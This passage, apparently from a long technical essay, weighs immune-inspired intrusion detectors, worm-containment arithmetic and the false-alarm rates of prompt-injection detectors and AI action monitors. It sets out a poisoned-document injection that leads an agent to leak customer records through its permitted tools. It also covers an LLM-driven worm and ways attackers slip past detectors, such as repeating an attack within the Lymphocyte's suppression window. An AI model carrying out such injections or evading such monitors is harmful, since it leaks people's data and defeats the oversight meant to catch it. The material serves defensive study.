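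A later test gave less favourable results. In *Revisiting LISYS*, Balthrop, Forrest and Glickman ran a simplified version on two weeks of traffic from six computers behind a firewall, recorded in November 2001, and then on attacks they carried out themselves. Two of the five attacks in the first group stood out clearly from normal traffic. In a recording with a stealthy scan followed by a noisy one, LISYS detected nothing wrong in the first half. However, it reacted very strongly to a full scan of a machine's services. The paper says that immune-inspired work had not yet produced an industrial-strength intrusion detection system.

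### The case against negative selection

In 2001, Kim and Bentley argued in *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System* that LISYS works only because it records just three facts about each connection. Those facts can't reveal an intrusion within an otherwise normal connection, such as unauthorised access from a remote machine. Kim and Bentley instead described each connection with 33 fields, including its duration and number of packets, and gave each field ten possible values.

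The training set contained 154 connections. With r = 4, the formulas predicted that 955 candidates would yield 535 valid patterns, enough to detect 80% of abnormal strings. After a day of computing, the program had found no valid patterns.

With r = 9, the algorithm found a valid pattern after two or three candidates, but each valid pattern took about 70 seconds to find, so collecting 1,000 took roughly 20 hours. These patterns matched less than 16% of the connections in each of four simulated intrusions and 12.63% of harmless connections, so they barely distinguished intrusions from harmless traffic. Kim and Bentley calculated that a detection rate of 80% would require 643,775,165 patterns, which would take about 1,429 years to generate.

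The estimate of 1,429 years is probably too high. For the reported settings, the paper's own formula gives about 71 million patterns, which would take nearly 160 years at the same speed. That speed is also oddly slow. Checking three candidates against 154 connections takes fewer than 500 comparisons, which should have taken far less than 70 seconds even on a 400 MHz computer, so most of the time was probably spent on something other than applying the rule. The formula had also failed badly at r = 4, so it may be unreliable at r = 9. The measured detection and false-alarm rates are better evidence against the method than the time estimate.

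Balthrop and colleagues also object to the data, because the recording covered only about 16 minutes, which they consider too short to establish what is normal. They add that when the normal data are fixed, patterns don't have to be found by random search. Algorithms based on dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones, can generate them in time proportional to the size of the input.

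The 32-bit example shows why this is possible. With r = 8, a run of eight bits can start in 25 places, and there are 256 possible runs at each place, or 6,400 in total. A program can mark all the runs that occur in normal data, work out which of the others can join up into a complete string, and build patterns from those, without generating 20 million candidates. This answers the objection about how much work preparation takes, but it doesn't remove the holes or reduce the number of patterns a device has to store and check. Balthrop and colleagues found that random generation worked well enough for data that keep changing.

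Others questioned whether the method was worth speeding up. Stibor, Timmis and Eckert (2005), in *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection defined over Hamming Shape-Space*, conclude that computer scientists had copied the immune system too naively and that negative selection is "not appropriate and not applicable" for detecting network intrusions. Stibor, Mohr and colleagues (2005), in *Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?*, found that a variant using lists of real numbers instead of strings needed examples of both normal and abnormal behaviour to classify accurately. A one-class support vector machine, a standard method that draws a boundary around the normal examples, needed only the normal ones. This undercuts much of the appeal of negative selection, which was supposed to find new attacks without having seen any old ones.

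Kim and Bentley suggest keeping negative selection, but only as a filter that removes harmful patterns while another process produces good ones, which is closer to what the thymus does.

### Looking for damage

Even a perfect version of negative selection would flag harmless novelties, since every software update is non-self when it arrives. The immune system has the same problem, because attacking a harmless foreign substance can damage the body for no benefit. The immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed the danger theory, in which the immune system responds to signs of damage rather than to foreignness. A detector built on this principle would ignore a new program as long as the machine showed no signs of damage, and could react to a familiar program that began to do harm.

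Dendritic cells pick up protein fragments along with chemical evidence about the state of the tissue. The dendritic cell algorithm applies this idea to computers. According to *Dendritic Cells for SYN Scan Detection* (2010), it classifies things by the circumstances in which they appear, rather than by matching patterns as negative selection does.

*The Deterministic Dendritic Cell Algorithm* (Greensmith and Aickelin, 2010) describes a version of the algorithm without random elements, so a reader can follow a calculation by hand. It has two kinds of input, signals and antigens. Signals are regular measurements of the machine, and the designer labels each one as danger or safe. Antigens identify the things under suspicion. If these are running programs, each action by a program produces one antigen with that program's identification number.

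The detector contains a population of artificial cells that all receive the same signals, and it hands out antigens to them in turn. At each reading, with danger signal D and safe signal S, every cell adds D + S to a running total and D − 2S to a score k. The total measures how much evidence the cell has received, and k measures whether that evidence indicates danger or safety. When the total reaches the cell's limit, the cell reports its antigens and its k, then starts again from zero. A positive k means the antigens appeared in a dangerous period. A program's final score is the share of its antigens that cells reported with a positive k.

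Suppose a server runs a backup program and an agent that reads documents. The danger signal rises with traffic to outside addresses, and the safe signal with traffic to the company's own machines. In the third second, the agent starts copying records to an outside address. Cell A has a limit of 40 and Cell B a limit of 80.

| Second | D | S | D + S | D − 2S | Cell A | Cell B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
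| 1 | 5 | 20 | 25 | −35 | Collects | Collects |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 25 | −35 | Reports k = −70 (safe) | Collects |
| 3 | 40 | 5 | 45 | +30 | Reports k = +30 (danger) | Reports k = −40 (safe) |
| 4 | 40 | 5 | 45 | +30 | Reports k = +30 (danger) | Collects |
| 5 | 40 | 5 | 45 | +30 | Reports k = +30 (danger) | Reports k = +60 (danger) |

The agent acts twice in each of the last three seconds, and each cell receives one of the two antigens from each second. Five of the agent's six antigens end up in a dangerous report, so its score is 0.83. The backup program acts twice in each of the first three seconds. Only one of its six antigens ends up in a dangerous report, so its score is 0.17. Because their limits differ, Cell A reacts within a second of the change, while Cell B collects signals over a longer period and is less easily affected by a brief burst of traffic.

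The algorithm finds programs that are active when things go wrong, whether or not they are responsible. If the backup program had continued to act twice a second until the end, five of its ten antigens would have been in dangerous reports, and its score would have risen to 0.5 without any change in its behaviour.

Greensmith and Aickelin tested their version on a recording of a port scan, in which a program tries the network services of other machines to see which respond. Their danger signal was the rate of outgoing packets, and their safe signal was high when that rate was steady. The recording contained about 25,000 antigens but only 38 pairs of signal readings. The scanning program scored 0.969 and its parent process 0.830. Among the programs they classed as normal, the command shell scored 0.623 and the remote login service 0.202.

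All four were on the correct side of the 0.69 threshold. The command shell was close to it, though, and an earlier version with random elements had given the shell a value of 0.711. Greensmith and Aickelin regard the shell as a borderline case because it helped launch the scan.

They set the threshold by dividing the average danger signal by the average safe signal. In the agent example, the danger readings add up to 130 and the safe readings to 55, so the threshold would have been about 2.4, which no score could reach because scores cannot exceed 1. The algorithm also produces its final scores only after it has processed all the data. To stop an attack in progress, a detector would need to calculate scores for short periods or act on the cells' individual reports.

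### A straight line and the choice of signals

*Geometrical Insights into the Dendritic Cell Algorithm* (Stibor, Oates and colleagues, 2009) showed that the algorithm's signal processing is a collection of linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a fixed number. In Greensmith and Aickelin's version, a cell reports danger when the sum of its danger readings is more than twice the sum of its safe readings. On a graph of danger against safety, the boundary between reporting danger and not reporting it is a straight line. The cells cover different periods, but their boundaries are parallel, so adding cells does not change the boundary's shape.

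In some problems, no single straight line can separate suspicious cases from normal ones. Suppose heavy traffic is normal while staff are at work and suspicious at night, whereas silence is normal at night and suspicious during the day. If a designer measures only traffic and the number of staff at work, no straight line will separate the two suspicious cases from the two normal ones. Adding a third measurement, the gap between actual traffic and the usual traffic for that number of staff, would make the problem easy, but only because the designer would have solved the difficult part before the algorithm starts.

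In *Quiet in Class* (2013), Gu, Feyereisl and colleagues accept the criticism, although Greensmith and Aickelin are among them. They asked whether the rest of the algorithm was useful. The cells judge whole periods instead of single readings, and this averaging removes noise. They generated 100 artificial datasets in which a system alternated between normal and abnormal periods, with varying overlap between the two. They compared the algorithm with a support vector machine that was also limited to straight boundaries but learned its weights from examples.

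The dendritic cell algorithm made fewer errors than the support vector machine on its own, but the support vector machine did better than the algorithm when the researchers averaged its output over time. Averaging over fixed periods worked better than copying the artificial cells, which use shorter periods when signals are stronger. The algorithm's advantage in this test therefore came from smoothing over time, which engineers could already do with a simpler and better method. Gu and colleagues caution that they tested only artificial data, and they did not test how the algorithm links dangerous periods to particular programs.

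If the calculation is this simple, most of the detector's knowledge must lie in the choice of signals. To detect the port scan, somebody had to know that scanning sends out many packets and whether it sends them at a steady pace. *Introducing Dendritic Cells as a Novel Immune-Inspired Algorithm for Anomoly Detection* (2010) describes a prototype that had to classify data about possible cancer cells. For danger signals, its designers chose the four measurements that varied most. Gu and colleagues assigned each measurement to a category by calculating how closely it followed the correct answers. That method requires examples of attacks, or at least of abnormal behaviour, so it offers much less hope of detecting something nobody has seen before.

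Dendritic cells respond to signs of damage that evolution has selected over a very long time, but a company has to choose the signs its detectors respond to. Crashes, failed requests and sudden increases in load are fairly easy to measure, but theft may cause none of them.

### An agent that uses only permitted tools

The agent in the opening case was detectable because it connected to an unknown host. Suppose the company also allows it to look up customer orders and email suppliers. Normally, it reads a supplier's document, looks up an order, files a summary and emails the supplier. Then it reads a poisoned document containing an instruction to include the names and addresses of twenty other customers in the email. The agent makes the same four tool calls in the usual order, and the data goes to the supplier or someone impersonating the supplier.

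A negative-selection detector that records the sequence of tools cannot detect this attack. The sequence is identical to one in the normal data, so training removed every pattern that could match it. The detection rate is zero with 45 patterns and would stay zero with any larger number. Using different patterns at ten sites doesn't help, because every site misses the attack. Rearranging the data doesn't help either. It worked for the string 111 because a new arrangement could reveal how that string differed from all the normal ones, but a string identical to a normal one stays identical in every arrangement.

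Forrest and colleagues recognised a milder form of the problem in 1994, when they observed that a virus made entirely of rearranged pieces of the protected program would escape detection. They proposed cutting the data into pieces of a different length at each site. This works because the order of the pieces is new, but in the agent's case the order is also the usual one. Hofmeyr and Forrest acknowledge that an event can be legitimate at one time and illegitimate at another, and that LISYS can't always classify such events correctly.

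The detector could also count the customers named in each email. If normal emails named only one, an email naming twenty would be non-self. But the attacker could ask for one extra name in each of twenty emails, and some ordinary emails probably name two customers. Recording the recipient, the length of the text and the time of day as well would make imitation harder. It would also make more ordinary emails look new, and produce long strings like those that gave Kim and Bentley so much trouble.

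The danger rule does no better with the signals in the table. The email leaves through the company's own mail server, so the readings stay at 5 for danger and 20 for safety, and k falls by 35 as it does on any quiet day. The detector would therefore count the theft as evidence of safety. A designer could use the number of unrelated customers in outgoing emails as the danger signal. If that raised D to 40 and lowered S to 5, Cell A would report danger at once. But a designer who had foreseen this kind of theft could forbid such emails with a fixed rule in the mail server, which would stop the message before it left, while a signal that measures harm rises only after the harm has begun.

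The attack differs from ordinary work in the source of the request. Normally the company's instructions determine which data the agent looks up, but in the attack a supplier's document does. If the detector's records omit the source and are otherwise identical in the two cases, any rule must give both the same verdict. A detector that blocked the theft would then also block the agent's ordinary emails to suppliers.

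## How fast a local response must be

Containment means keeping an attack from spreading beyond the machines it has already reached. For an attack that copies itself, a short calculation shows how quickly detectors must act and how many infections they can miss while still containing it.

### The containment condition

A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to another. Suppose an infected machine infects others at an average rate of b per second for as long as it stays active. With probability q, a detector catches the infection and isolates the machine after a delay of d seconds. Otherwise the machine stays active for a much longer time L, until someone cleans it or switches it off. On average it is active for qd + (1 − q)L seconds, so the number of others it infects is

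R = b[qd + (1 − q)L]

If R is 2, ten infected machines infect 20 others, which infect 40. If R is 0.5, the ten infect five, which infect two or three, and the outbreak soon dies out. Any R below 1 has the same result, but a company should aim well below 1 because one infected machine leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) infections, counting its own. That is two infections when R is 0.5 and 100 when R is 0.99.

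If the detectors catch every infection, d only has to be shorter than 1/b, the average time an infected machine takes to infect another. If they act almost instantly but miss some infections, the share they miss has to be smaller than 1/(bL), where bL is the number of machines that one missed machine goes on to infect. If bL is 50, the detectors have to miss fewer than one infection in 50.

A machine without a detector counts as a miss, so if 90% of machines have a detector and each detector catches 95% of infections, q is 0.855. The formula also assumes that misses are independent, which is often wrong because identical detectors tend to miss the same worm everywhere. An average q of 0.98 could mean that the detectors stop 49 worms and let the fiftieth spread freely.

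### Slammer and the value of half a second

On 25 January 2003 the Slammer worm infected at least 75,000 machines running Microsoft database software, through a flaw that Microsoft had patched about six months earlier. The worm carried no destructive code, but its traffic overloaded networks, causing flight cancellations and cash machine failures. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines.

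Exponential growth with a doubling time of 8.5 seconds gives b = ln 2/8.5, or about 0.08 per second. The report also gives a rate of about seven new infections a minute per infected machine, or 0.12 per second, and presents the two figures as equivalent, but at that rate the number of infected machines would double every six seconds. The 8.5 seconds may come from dividing 60 seconds by seven, which ignores the fact that new victims start infecting others straight away.

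The worm's scanning rate is a rough check on b. An infected machine tried about 4,000 random addresses a second, and at least 75,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses were vulnerable, so b was at least 0.07. A value of 0.08 is therefore reasonable, though the true one may be higher.

A value of 600 seconds is adequate for L, because the worm had few machines left to infect after ten minutes. With that value, a machine that no detector caught would infect 48 others.

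*Adaptive Cybersecurity Architecture for Digital Product Ecosystems Using Agentic AI* (Olayinka, Jeswani and Iloh, 2025) gives some values for d from a 72-hour run of a simulated Kubernetes cluster, with AI agents placed beside the workloads. The agents learned normal behaviour, scored risks locally and changed access rules themselves. They responded in 220 milliseconds on average. A central system in which machine-learning software raised alerts took 540 milliseconds, and a conventional firewall update took 750. The agents were 3.4 times as fast as the firewall update, but only about 2.5 times as fast as the central system.

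The table shows R for Slammer with these three delays and with a much longer one.

| Infections caught | d = 0.22 s | d = 0.54 s | d = 0.75 s | d = 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 1.27 |
| 98% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.74 |
| 95% | 2.42 | 2.44 | 2.46 | 3.16 |

If the detectors catch everything, even a ten-second response is fast enough. A machine infected with the Slammer worm tried about 3,000 addresses in 0.75 seconds but infected only 0.06 other machines on average, because nearly all of those addresses had nothing to infect.

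Missed infections affect R far more than delay does. Detectors can miss 2.05% of infections before R reaches 1 if the delay is 0.22 seconds, and 1.96% if it is 0.75 seconds. Responding half a second sooner therefore raises the limit by less than 0.1 percentage points. With b at 0.12, the limit is about 1.3% for either delay. Reducing the miss rate from 2% to 1% roughly halves R, whereas removing the delay but still missing 2% would only lower R to 0.96.

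By this standard, detection accuracy might be the more useful result in Olayinka and colleagues' simulation. It was 89% for the agents and 64–79% for the comparison systems. But accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, including those on harmless events, so it does not give the detection rate. If the agents did miss 11% of infections, R for Slammer would be 5.3.

The simulation also didn't test whether an attack spread from one workload to another. The 220 milliseconds run from detection to action, so they exclude the time the agents took to notice that something was wrong. Olayinka and colleagues report that the services hosting the agents used less than 10% of processor and memory capacity, which is encouraging for small devices but isn't evidence that the agents contain attacks.

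An extra half second of delay would matter against a worm that used a list of vulnerable addresses instead of searching at random. If each infection produced two new victims a second and the detectors caught every infection, a delay of 0.22 seconds would give an R of 0.44 and a delay of 0.75 seconds would give 1.5. The detectors could also miss far fewer infections than with a random search, only about one in 2,000 with the shorter delay and the same L.

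Speed also matters when the attacker wants data. In the opening case, if the agent copies 100 records a second, the company loses 22 records in 0.22 seconds and 75 in 0.75 seconds. R is irrelevant there because the attack does harm without infecting a second machine.

A company can also reduce R by shortening L. If a second system finds and isolates the missed machines after two minutes instead of ten, the detectors can miss almost 10% of Slammer infections instead of 2%. Central monitoring could be that second system, because it has access to the traffic of a machine whose own detector has failed, and it would have two minutes to respond rather than a fraction of a second.

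A local response would have to act automatically. Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which is quick for people, but by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, the journal version of their report, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) call for tools that detect and respond to worms without waiting for a person. They also note that Slammer was unusually easy to block because it used a network port that few essential services needed. If it had spread through ordinary web traffic, blocking that traffic could have done more harm than the worm.

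### Coverage on a simulated Internet

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) studied the same trade-off between speed and coverage by simulating the Code-Red worm, which had infected almost 360,000 web servers in 2001. Each infected server in the simulation probed ten random addresses a second. The researchers first assumed an ideal defence in which every machine on the Internet took part, and counted it as fully effective if no more than 1% of vulnerable machines were infected within 24 hours.

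One version of the defence used blacklisting, in which every machine ignores traffic from a server once the system has identified it as infected. This worked as long as the system reacted within 20 minutes. The containment condition gives the same limit. At ten probes a second, with 360,000 vulnerable servers among 4.3 billion addresses, b is about 0.00084 per second, so 1/b is just under 20 minutes.

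The other version used content filtering. As soon as the system detected the first infection, it worked out a pattern that identified the worm, and after the reaction time every machine dropped matching traffic. This allowed a reaction time of two hours, because a shared pattern protects every machine at once, while blacklisting stops one infected server at a time.

By a similar calculation, the Slammer worm, growing at 0.08 per second, would take about 83 seconds to spread from one machine to 750, or 1% of its known victims. A defence that had to isolate each infected machine separately would have about 12 seconds for each. Detectors that share the patterns they find can therefore be several times slower, but they depend on whatever distributes those patterns.

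The ideal defence reached every machine, but when the researchers tried more realistic arrangements, coverage became the main problem. In one, the 100 largest Internet providers filtered all traffic that crossed their networks, which covered 99.7% of the paths between networks. A worm that probed 100 addresses a second infected at least 18% of the vulnerable machines within a day, even when the providers reacted in under a second. With the ideal defence, a reaction time of 18 minutes was enough to hold a worm of this speed to 10%.

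The paper attributes this to the remaining 0.3% of paths, but its table shows that 1.1% of the paths between individual vulnerable machines were open, partly because machines on the same network can reach each other without passing through a filter at its border. A company that filters only at its network's border has the same gap, and detectors on individual machines are one way to close it.

But the simulations are also evidence against leaving all filtering to the edge, because filters at a few large providers worked better than filters at thousands of customer networks. When 75% of customer networks filtered traffic at their own borders, with a reaction time of two hours, Code-Red still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. When the 40 largest providers did the filtering instead, it infected less than 5%. The providers' filters worked better because they also protected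 customers who had installed none.

*Internet Quarantine* judges each defence by a bad outcome rather than the average one. With no defence, Code-Red infected an average of 55% of vulnerable machines after four hours, but it infected more than 80% in one simulation out of 20, because some worms find several victims early by luck. R is also an average, so a company whose R is just below 1 will sometimes have a much larger outbreak than the formula suggests.

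### Worms that adapt to each machine

Unlike Slammer, which attacked one flaw in one way, the worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) uses a language model to choose a different attack for each machine. The researchers ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chain of copies in a run averaged 5.1 generations.

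The infection took about five days to reach half the network, which was very slow compared with Slammer. The number of infected machines grew roughly linearly at first rather than exponentially, so no single value of b fits. Exponential growth from one machine to half of the 33 in five days would give a b of 0.56 per day. If the first machine had done all the infecting, b would have been about 3.2 per day. The initial rate was probably between the two.

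The table shows what each value would mean for a company whose analysts isolate an infected machine one hour after its detector raises an alarm.

| | b = 0.56 per day | b = 3.2 per day |
|---|---|---|
| Longest delay if detectors catch everything | 43 hours | 7.5 hours |
| Misses allowed if missed machines stay active for 7 days | 25% | 3.9% |
| Misses allowed if missed machines stay active for 30 days | 5.8% | 0.9% |

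An analyst who takes an hour to respond is fast enough in every column. Replacing the analyst with a detector that acts in 0.22 seconds would raise the 3.9% limit only to 4.5%, so speed can't justify local response against a worm like this.

However, a slow worm is not necessarily easier to contain. If nobody finds the missed machines for a month, the company must miss fewer than 1% of infections at the higher rate, which is a stricter limit than for Slammer. The number of victims per missed machine depends on b multiplied by L, so a slower worm can infect as many machines as a faster one if the missed machines go unfound for longer.

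Guan and colleagues attribute the worm's pace to the hundreds of model runs each target requires, and they expect it to spread faster as hardware and models improve. A worm ten times as fast would leave between 45 minutes and about four hours to isolate each machine. An analyst on duty could still act in time, but a company without staff at night might not.

The experiment measured spread without any defence, so it gives no value for q. Every machine had at least one flaw the worm could exploit, every machine could reach every other, and none ran antivirus software, an active firewall or any other detector. The researchers call this open layout a worst case and recommend dividing networks into small segments. A machine that can reach only four others can infect at most four, however long it stays active. They also recommend finding and patching flaws faster, and checking the identity behind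 every request, including those from inside the network.

The test worm should have been fairly easy to detect, because the researchers deliberately gave it no way to hide. It left regular traces in network traffic and reused the same stolen logins across machines. More than half of its individual attempts to take over a machine failed, so a detector on the target might often have had several chances to notice it. Guan and colleagues warn that a real attacker could instruct the model to hide its activity, which would reduce q.

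Adaptation also makes shared patterns less useful. As *Internet Quarantine* notes, if every copy of a worm looks different, content filtering works no better than blacklisting. A company might cope with that if it had hours to isolate each machine. Against an attack as fast as Slammer, it would lose most of the extra time that sharing provides, unless its detectors looked for signs that stay the same across attacks, such as repeated use of stolen logins.

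### TNO's Lymphocyte

In *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks*, Gijsen, Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues (2026) tested an immune-inspired detector on running software. They work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and Fontys, a university of applied sciences. Their detector, the Lymphocyte, is a sidecar, a small program that runs next to an application.

The Lymphocyte uses Kubernetes' existing "liveness probes", simple requests that Kubernetes regularly sends to each application to check that it is working. If an application doesn't answer, Kubernetes replaces its container (the isolated package it runs in) with a fresh one started from a clean copy. The Lymphocyte intercepts these probes and withholds the answer when its rules indicate an attack, so Kubernetes replaces the container. This removes whatever the attacker has left in memory or temporary files,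 including undetected malware. The researchers compare this response to the innate immune system because it works in the same general way without analysing the cause.

In the test, each Lymphocyte had one rule, which required signs of a break-in or an attack on passwords, followed by signs of malicious code running. Two monitoring tools in the cluster supplied this evidence. Prometheus read the web server's log every second and matched entries to a public catalogue of attack techniques, and Alert Manager grouped the alerts every five seconds and sent them to the right sidecar. Each Lymphocyte decided locally but relied on these shared tools, so an attacker who disabled them could cut off the evidence to every Lymphocyte in the cluster. The researchers say that the sidecar and both tools need their own access controls.

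The target was the Damn Vulnerable Web Application, which has deliberate security flaws so that people can practise attacking it. In both scenarios the attacker first guessed passwords by brute force. In one, the attacker then used an SQL injection, which sends unauthorised commands to a database through a web form. In the other, the attacker used a command injection, which runs commands on the server itself. Each scenario ran ten times, with two cycles of attack and recovery per run.

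All the attacks succeeded at first, but the Lymphocyte detected every one and had the container replaced. Detection took an average of 3.2 seconds in the first scenario and 3.8 in the second, and replacement took another 9.1 and 9.6 seconds. The researchers had expected detection to take about three seconds, because an event waits on average half a second for the log reader and two and a half seconds for alert grouping. Detection alone took around 15 times as long as the entire response in Olayinka and colleagues' simulation.

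A delay of three or four seconds would be short enough for Slammer if the detectors caught every infection. The Lymphocyte caught all 40 attacks in the test, but that isn't enough to show that they would. A detector that missed 7% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of catching 40 in a row. Ruling out a 2% miss rate with the same confidence would take about 150 attacks without a miss, and the attacks would have to be more varied than two scripts. The paper also reports no false-alarm rate, which matters because a needless restart interrupts a working service.

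An outbreak with R below 1 dies out only if nobody starts it again. An attacker outside the network can repeat the attack because the new container has the same flaw as the old one. The researchers therefore asked how much of the time the application would be usable.

They answered this with a Markov model, in which a system moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Each container is either working, infected or restarting. The model has four copies of the web server that share the work, and the target was for an average of three of them (75%) to be working and uninfected. An attacker compromises a container after an average of one minute, ten minutes or an hour, and the infection then spreads to a neighbouring container after 15 seconds or five minutes. A restart takes ten seconds. The researchers varied the scanning interval, which covers detection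 and the wait for the next probe, from one to 30 seconds.

In a simplified case, an attacker compromises a single container after 60 seconds on average, and the container then spends three seconds infected and ten restarting. It is usable for 60 of every 73 seconds, or 82% of the time. This figure is lower if infections also spread between containers. Most of the lost time comes from the restart, so a quicker restart could help more than quicker detection.

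When compromise took ten minutes and spread took 15 seconds, scanning every 18 seconds was enough to meet the target. When compromise took one minute and spread still took 15 seconds, the interval could be no longer than three seconds. The researchers conclude that the target was feasible in every scenario they examined, but three seconds is slightly less than the average detection time they measured in either set of runs. In the worst case, the Lymphocyte would need faster monitoring than it had in the test. An average of 75% can also include moments when two or more containers are down together.

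Another problem was that Kubernetes begins to delay restarts when a container restarts too often, since the usual cause is a faulty program that will only crash again. In the experiment, the delays began after five restarts. In the model, every restart takes about ten seconds, however many came before. In the simplified case above, the container would reach its fifth restart after about six minutes, and from then on the real system could do worse than the model predicts. The researchers mention similar behaviour in a commercial platform for industrial controllers.

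When the Lymphocyte detects an attack technique, it raises its threat level, then lowers it again after 60 seconds. During that minute it ignores any repeat of the same technique. Without a rule like this the threat level would keep rising, but the rule lets an attacker get past the detector by repeating the same attack within the minute. A copy of Slammer active for a full minute would infect almost five other machines.

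Gijsen and colleagues call this the suppression dilemma. A detector that suppresses repeated signals only briefly may restart a healthy service again and again, but longer suppression gives attackers an opening. Engineers could shorten the 60 seconds or use a "leaky bucket", a counter that rises with each suspicious event and drains steadily. LISYS used a similar counter, which left it open to slow attacks. Gijsen and colleagues doubt that replacing the rules with a trained AI agent would solve the problem. They expect different applications and attacks to need different settings, and they point out that evolution hasn't produced a universal answer either, since people still get allergies.

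The group says its work is preliminary. Its scenario was an AI agent that breaks in to mine cryptocurrency, checks whether its software is still running and attacks again if it isn't. In the experiments, though, people wrote the attack scripts, no language model took part, and the attacker installed no mining software. The four copies of the web server were only modelled. The researchers also want whoever is in charge of a system to be able to switch off its automatic restarts immediately.

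They also left the flaw in the web application unpatched, so the attacker and the Lymphocyte could have gone on indefinitely. Ending the contest would require a person or another program to find and fix the flaw. A restart makes that harder because it can erase traces of how the attacker got in along with the malware. The group is now working on software that would save logs and other evidence before each restart and suggest repairs, and expects choosing the best repair to be the difficult part.

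## False alarms and responses that do harm

To contain a worm like Slammer, detectors must miss no more than about 2% of infections. Making them more sensitive reduces the number they miss, but also makes them flag more harmless events. Because harmless events vastly outnumber attacks, even a tiny false-alarm rate can produce so many false alarms that the real ones are hard to find.

### The base-rate problem

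Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, uses a medical test to introduce the problem of false alarms. The test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and the disease affects one person in 10,000. Out of a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick. This result often surprises people because they overlook the base rate, which is how common the disease is.

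For a detector, the equivalent of that 1% is its precision, the share of alarms that real attacks cause. If p is the share of events that are attacks, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

precision = pD / [pD + (1 − p)F]

Axelsson applied this to a small network that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, two-thirds of the alarms are real. If the detection rate falls to 70%, 58% of the alarms are still real. But if the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% are real even with perfect detection, and Axelsson expects everyone to ignore the alarms at that point.

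Morris proposes billions of devices, but an example with one million shows the problem with false alarms. Suppose each device's detector classifies 1,000 events a day and one event in a million is an attack. Together, the detectors classify a billion events a day, including 1,000 attacks. With a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, they raise 990 true alarms and about a million false ones, so roughly one alarm in 1,000 is real. On average, each device raises about one false alarm a day and is attacked once every 1,000 days.

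Better detection hardly helps, since catching every attack would add only ten true alarms a day. For half the alarms to be real, F must be about as small as pD, which here is just under one in a million. The immune-inspired system LISYS had a false-alarm rate of about 0.007% in simulation. At that rate, the million devices would raise 70,000 false alarms a day, and only 1.4% of all alarms would be real.

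The required false-alarm rate depends on how much activity each judgement covers. A detector that judged once an hour would make 24 judgements a day instead of 1,000, and about one in 24,000 would concern an attack. A false-alarm rate of one in 24,000 would then give a precision of one half. But an hour of activity has more chances to look suspicious than a single event, so the false-alarm rate per judgement would probably rise. Judgements would also come up to an hour late, which is too late to stop a fast attack.

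### Asking for a second opinion

A device could run three detectors and respond only if at least two detect a threat. If each has a false-alarm rate of F and their false alarms are independent, the combined rate is 3F²(1 − F) + F³. For F = 0.1% this is about three in a million, which cuts a million false alarms a day to 3,000. The detection rate rises from 99% to 99.97% if the misses are independent too. Precision rises from 0.1% to 25%.

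If the three detectors are identical, they make the same mistakes and the vote changes nothing. Real detectors are likely to fall between identical and independent. The table shows what happens if some of each detector's false alarms come from harmless events that trigger all three, while the rest are independent.

| Share of false alarms common to all three | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
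| 0% | 3,000 | 25% |
| 1% | 13,000 | 7% |
| 10% | 102,000 | 1% |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

Even a 1% overlap more than quadruples the number of false alarms, so a company that relies on voting needs to know how much its detectors have in common. Detectors with different names can behave identically. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found that two prompt injection detectors, InjecGuard and PIGuard, matched each other's scores on every input in the study, so using both would have added no information on those inputs.

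Voting also makes weak detectors weaker. If each of three independent detectors catches 20% of attacks, two of them agree on only about 10%.

Another form of confirmation uses a second check only when the first raises an alarm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a system for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. A language model told to err towards blocking first gives a quick yes-or-no verdict on an action. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same material again with instructions to reason carefully. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, the second stage reduced the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%.

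The two stages differ only in their final instruction, so they are far from independent. The second still removed about 95% of the false alarms, probably because careful reasoning is a different enough way of judging. But a second stage that can only cancel alarms also cancels some real ones. Adding it raised the share of missed actions from 6.6% to 17% on 52 cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts at data theft.

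### False alarms from prompt-injection detectors

Liu measured how often fifteen detectors flag harmless text that an agent receives from its tools. To ensure the text was harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two sets of simulated tasks, without any attacker or language model. AgentDojo, which includes banking and travel tasks, supplied 339 outputs, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, supplied 1,533. Liu counted a task as stopped if the detector flagged any of the tool outputs in that task. The table shows six of the detectors. The last column gives the share of attacks they caught when Liu set the threshold to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless outputs.

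| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | Tasks stopped, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Tasks stopped, τ-bench | Attacks caught (AgentDojo / τ-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 61% / 61% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 82% / 100% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 74% / 91% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% | 2% / 53% |
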